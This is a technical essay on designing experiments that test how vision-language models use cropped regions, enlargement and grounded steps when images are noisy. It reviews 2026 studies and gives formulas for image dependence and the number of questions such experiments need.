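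Replacing a noisy image partway through a run can leave the effects of its noise in the model's internal states at the text positions. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on Qwen3-VL-4B that copied these states from a run with the real image into a run with random pixels. The model then answered 82% of recognition questions and 96% of localisation questions correctly, so much of the information from the image had evidently already passed into the text positions. An experimenter who swaps the image therefore also has to recompute those states.

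### Supplying the correct region

The region switch uses boxes the model chose. Supplying the annotated box instead shows how much a perfect choice would help. *Look Before You Reason* (2026) reports this test on clean images, for a model that predicts a box but doesn't encode a crop. Annotated boxes fixed 20.7% of the errors the model made with its own boxes on V*, 16.3% on HR-Bench and 38.1% on COCO-ObjQA, a set of questions about objects. Repeating this at several noise levels would be a simple test of the wrong-region explanation. As noise increases, the share of errors that annotated boxes fix should rise if noise mainly moves the model's boxes, and fall if it mainly makes the evidence illegible.

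*LOCI* (2026) reports a similar test in which adding the correct crops and their coordinates raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on V* from 83.0% to 98.2%. The study concludes that localisation is the main bottleneck, but the crops also magnified the evidence, so the gain isn't due to localisation alone. The conditions in *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) would help separate the two effects. They include a box drawn on the unchanged image, a crop, and the full image with an enlarged panel beside it, all with the same question and scoring. The box shows the model where to look without magnifying anything.

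Scoring the boxes is a separate problem. *ZoomLynx* (2026) compared the first crops of two models on the same 193 questions. The centre of the crop fell inside the evidence in 86.0% of cases for one model and 59.1% for the other. However, a better-placed crop can still have a lower IoU if it includes more of the surroundings, so it would be sensible to record both the IoU and whether the crop contains all the evidence.

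### Putting something else in place of the region

A random crop controls for the extra tokens and the extra step, and a second copy of the whole image controls for having another view. Neither control separates the effect of finding the evidence from the effect of magnifying it.

Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, ran the most careful version of this comparison, using shrunken images instead of noisy ones. They supplied the correct region and changed only the second view. Among the questions that a model got wrong at first but right with a crop from the full-resolution original, they tested how many it would also get right with a second view that needs fewer resources. Each figure in parentheses is for the same operation on a random region of the same size. The results combine V* and ZoomBench, another test of fine detail, for first views with at most half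 as many pixels as the original.

| Second view | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The region's existing visual tokens, repeated | 4% (1%) | 9% (4%) | 8% (1%) |
| The shrunken image with the background masked | 23% (9%) | 38% (15%) | 32% (15%) |
| A crop of the shrunken image, not enlarged | 20% (2%) | 27% (4%) | 21% (2%) |
| The same crop, enlarged | 67% (1%) | 65% (2%) | 74% (2%) |

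The enlarged crop contained no new information, yet it fixed about two thirds of the failures. The detail had survived the shrinking, but the model couldn't use it until enlargement spread it over more tokens. A crop from a noisy photograph could plausibly also correct a first reading, if the noise has left the detail intact. When the first view had about 18 times fewer pixels than the original, enlarging the shrunken crop fixed just under half of the text failures, compared with about seven in ten on V*. Enlargement stopped helping text at about four times its original height and width, and larger sizes made results worse.

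These percentages don't give the net benefit of cropping, because Ge and colleagues studied only failures that the full-resolution crop had fixed. The crop also made between 3 and 53 correct answers wrong in each combination of model, benchmark and image size, and they left those out of the main analysis. Supplying the correct region also spared the models the difficult step of finding it. When the first view was 17 times smaller than the original, the models' own boxes covered the target on only 19 to 62% of questions.

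*AdaGround* (2026) reports a two-by-two test with a different result. The model had to find elements on a computer screen, given either the whole screen or a crop, at native scale or at four times the area. Enlarging the whole screen raised accuracy by 0.4 points on one benchmark and lowered it by 0.7 on another, and each change could easily be due to chance. Cropping at native scale raised accuracy by 8.1 points on the first benchmark and lowered it by 3.5 on the second. Cropping removes wrong candidates, which may matter more when the answer is itself a location. The enlargement was also much weaker in practice, at about 1.7 times the original scale, while Ge and colleagues found that objects needed to be 6 to 12 times their original size in each direction.

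The natural next step is to run Ge and colleagues' conditions on full-size grainy photographs. Comparing an enlarged noisy crop, an enlarged clean crop and a noisy crop at its original size would show how much of the benefit of a second look remains when the image is noisy, and whether magnification still causes it.

### Fresh noise and a different encoder

When a model crops a noisy photograph to examine a region again, the crop contains the same noise as the full image. To test whether this limits the model's ability to correct its first reading, let X be the clean photograph, and let N₁ and N₂ be two independent draws of noise of equal strength. In both conditions, the model receives X + N₁ as the full image and chooses the crop box from it. The crop comes from X + N₁ in one condition and X + N₂ in the other.

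The two crops are equally noisy on average, so any consistent difference in accuracy must come from how the noise in the crop relates to the noise in the overview. If accuracy is higher with N₂, sharing noise with the overview was making the second look less accurate. If accuracy is the same, the encoder may confuse a 3 with an 8 under any noise of that strength, or the model may not be using the crop. This control works only for random damage, because blurring the same photograph twice with the same settings gives the same result. None of the studies above ran this comparison.

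The robust-encoder studies described earlier, which mostly tested LLaVA, didn't record boxes. A follow-up experiment would run each encoder with and without crops, then compare the encoders by how much crops increase the performance drop under noise and how far the boxes move.

### Measuring dependence on the image

Rearranging the earlier formula for the relative drop gives h, the share of the image's contribution that noise destroys:

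h = (C − N) / (C − B)

where N is noisy accuracy, and C and B are clean and blind accuracy as before. An experimenter should measure B separately for direct answering and for answering with crops, because the prompt can change how well a model guesses, as the black-image test in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* suggests.

For example, Chen and Huang (2026), in *SelfThinker*, asked three models the same questions while varying the image. The models were BAGEL-7B, ThinkMorph-7B, which other researchers had built on BAGEL-7B, and SelfThinker, which Chen and Huang trained from ThinkMorph-7B. All three can generate images, but in this test they answered in words from a single image, without crops. They saw the real image, another question's image, a plain grey image, or the real image with its pixels in random order. Chen and Huang also shuffled tiles of the image, turned it into a mosaic and blurred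 it at several strengths.

On V*, SelfThinker scored 67.0% with the real image and 34.0% with scrambled pixels, so the image contributed 33 points. BAGEL-7B scored 48.7% and 37.7%, a contribution of 11 points. In the next table, B is the scrambled-pixel accuracy, and the blur is the strongest one tested, with a standard deviation of 8 pixels. The last two columns are calculated from the reported accuracies.

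| Benchmark | Model | Real image | Scrambled | Blurred | Relative drop | Contribution lost (h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* | BAGEL-7B | 48.7% | 37.7% | 42.4% | 13% | 57% |
| V* | SelfThinker | 67.0% | 34.0% | 46.1% | 31% | 63% |
| MMVP | BAGEL-7B | 66.0% | 50.3% | 49.0% | 26% | 108% |
| MMVP | SelfThinker | 78.0% | 46.0% | 62.7% | 20% | 48% |
| CV-Bench-2D | BAGEL-7B | 62.5% | 36.7% | 53.1% | 15% | 36% |
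| CV-Bench-2D | SelfThinker | 83.4% | 32.5% | 72.7% | 13% | 21% |
| CV-Bench-3D | BAGEL-7B | 58.8% | 51.4% | 55.0% | 6% | 51% |
| CV-Bench-3D | SelfThinker | 82.0% | 54.5% | 74.2% | 10% | 28% |

On V*, SelfThinker's relative drop is more than twice BAGEL's, but both models lose a similar share of what the image contributes. On CV-Bench-3D, SelfThinker has the larger relative drop but loses a smaller share. This is the pattern that the "more to lose" explanation predicts, although these models differ in their training, not in whether they use grounded steps. The shares are also imprecise when the image's contribution is small. BAGEL's 11-point contribution on V* has a standard error of about 5 points if we treat the two conditions as independent. Its share of 108% on MMVP only means that it did slightly worse with blur than with scrambled pixels.

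ThinkMorph-7B shows how this kind of test can go wrong. It scored 34.0% on V* with the real image and 36.6% with scrambled pixels, as if it didn't use the image. But when Chen and Huang disabled image generation, the model often stopped where it would have drawn a picture. It gave a final answer before stopping on only 32 to 73% of questions across five benchmarks. Unfinished answers don't fully explain these scores, since it was right on only 35.3% of the V* questions it answered. Direct answering can fail in a similar way. *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that GThinker, a reasoning model, often produced line breaks until it ran out of space when asked for a direct answer.

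The choice of replacement image also affects accuracy. On MMVP, SelfThinker scored 48.7% with a grey image, 46.3% with scrambled pixels and 26.7% with another question's image. A wrong image can point to a wrong answer, so this test measures misdirection as well as guessing. Models may also invent visual evidence. The GThinker study replaced images with plain grey ones and added the option "Cannot determine from the image". One model that ties its reasoning to coordinates still described a cave entrance below some trees.

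Choosing questions with low blind accuracy would make B less important. The nine models in *VisualNeedle* scored 32 to 46% on V* without any image, but only 1 to 8% on *VisualNeedle*. However, none reached 18% on *VisualNeedle* with the full image and no crops, so noise could not lower the accuracy of direct answering by much. A good test set would have low blind accuracy and questions that both methods can often answer when the image is clean.

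The alternative is to compare the methods at equal clean accuracy, for instance by keeping only the questions that both answered correctly, as Sun and colleagues did. Some of those answers will be lucky guesses, which may fail in a second run even without noise. It's safer to select the questions using one clean run and measure the drop in accuracy from a second clean run, with different random seeds if the model samples its answers.

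### How many questions the experiment needs

Comparing two drops involves four accuracies, so chance enters four times. If all four are near a value p and each condition uses a separate set of n questions, the standard error is

SE = √[4p(1 − p)/n]

With an accuracy of p = 0.6 and n = 50 questions per condition, which is probably how many bird questions Xu and colleagues had, the standard error of the difference between the two drops in accuracy is about 14 percentage points. A real 5-point difference would be too small to detect. An 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level requires a standard error of about 5/2.8, or 1.8 points, which takes about 3,000 questions per condition.

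Using the same questions in every condition helps, because a very easy question is right in all four and a very hard one is wrong in all four. Neither adds any chance variation to the comparison. If the results of any two conditions have correlation ρ across questions, the standard error becomes

SE = √[4p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)/n]

| Correlation between conditions | Standard error with 50 questions | Questions needed to detect 5 points |
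|---|---|---|
| 0 (different questions) | 13.9 points | 3,000 |
| 0.5 | 9.8 points | 1,500 |
| 0.8 | 6.2 points | 600 |

At 60% accuracy, a correlation of 0.8 between two conditions means that they disagree on about 10% of questions. Pairing helps much less when a tool changes many answers. In *VisualNeedle*, GPT-5.4 answered 75 of the 300 questions correctly only with crops and 20 only without them, so pairing reduces the standard error of the gain from crops only from about 3.4 points to 3.1. Both methods should also receive exactly the same damaged photographs, so that the noise is paired too.

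Detecting an interaction takes more questions than detecting a single effect. In the invented example, detecting the 6-point effect of the region would take about 1,050 unpaired questions, or 210 paired questions with a correlation of 0.8. Detecting the 4-point interaction between noise in the two views would take about 4,700 unpaired questions, or 940 paired at the same correlation.

Even paired comparisons can leave useful effects uncertain. In *ZoomLynx*, removing an enlarged view of the crop lowered accuracy by 4.4 points on the questions where the tool had enlarged something. The 95% confidence interval ran from no change to a loss of 8.7 points, and the smallest effect the comparison had an 80% chance of detecting was 6.2 points.

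If the experiment involves training, results also vary with the random seed, which resampling the questions doesn't capture. Chen and Huang resampled their questions 10,000 times and found that SelfThinker led a version trained without helper images by 3.3 points, with an interval from 1.7 to 5.0. They also trained SelfThinker 13 times with different random seeds, and its average benchmark score ranged from 60.7% to 64.0%, with a mean of 62.4%. The headline comparison uses the 64.0% model. Using the mean instead reduces the lead to 1.7 points.

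### Practical limits

The choice of noise can change the result. In the Qwen3-VL-4B experiment that copied internal states, the model recovered 82% of recognition answers when the replacement image was random pixels but 92% when it was black. *Where To Look?* (2026) also found that some measurements of which image regions matter to a model changed with the type of damage. *RECAP* (2026) describes a sensible protocol for the full image. It adds Gaussian noise, with standard deviations of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, before the model resizes the image. Even at the strongest level, a person can identify the relevant object. An experiment on grounded steps should also state whether it adds noise before or after resizing, and which version of the photograph each crop comes from.

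A clean crop beside a noisy image is unnatural, so the model might rely on the crop more than it would in ordinary use, or give it less weight because it doesn't match the full image. Using crops only slightly less noisy than the photograph would help, since a jump in accuracy between a nearly clean crop and a clean one would suggest that the mismatch matters. The region test avoids this problem if all the pixels stay noisy, because a different box in the same photograph looks ordinary.

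Changing one step also changes the later ones. When Wang and colleagues replaced crops during a run, some models kept requesting more until they reached the limit. An experimenter can measure the immediate effect by allowing one crop and then requiring an answer, and the total effect by letting the model continue. Both are worth reporting because only the immediate effect isolates the crop, but users experience the total effect. If the model continues, the conditions need equal budgets. *VistaHop* (2026), a benchmark of long visual searches, reserves a fixed number of turns for visual actions. When a control condition provides no crop, the turn returns an empty result, and the model can't use that turn for another text search.

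Closed models are harder to test. Wang and colleagues point out that o3 and o4-mini don't reveal the probabilities of their answers or let outsiders replace their intermediate crops. *VisualNeedle* partly avoids this by giving closed models an external crop tool, so the experimenter controls which crop the model receives. The same tool could return a crop of the region the model chose when shown the clean image. However, the model's own request would still be in its context, so it might notice that the crop shows a different region. The results would also be for the model with that external tool, which it may use differently from its built-in one.
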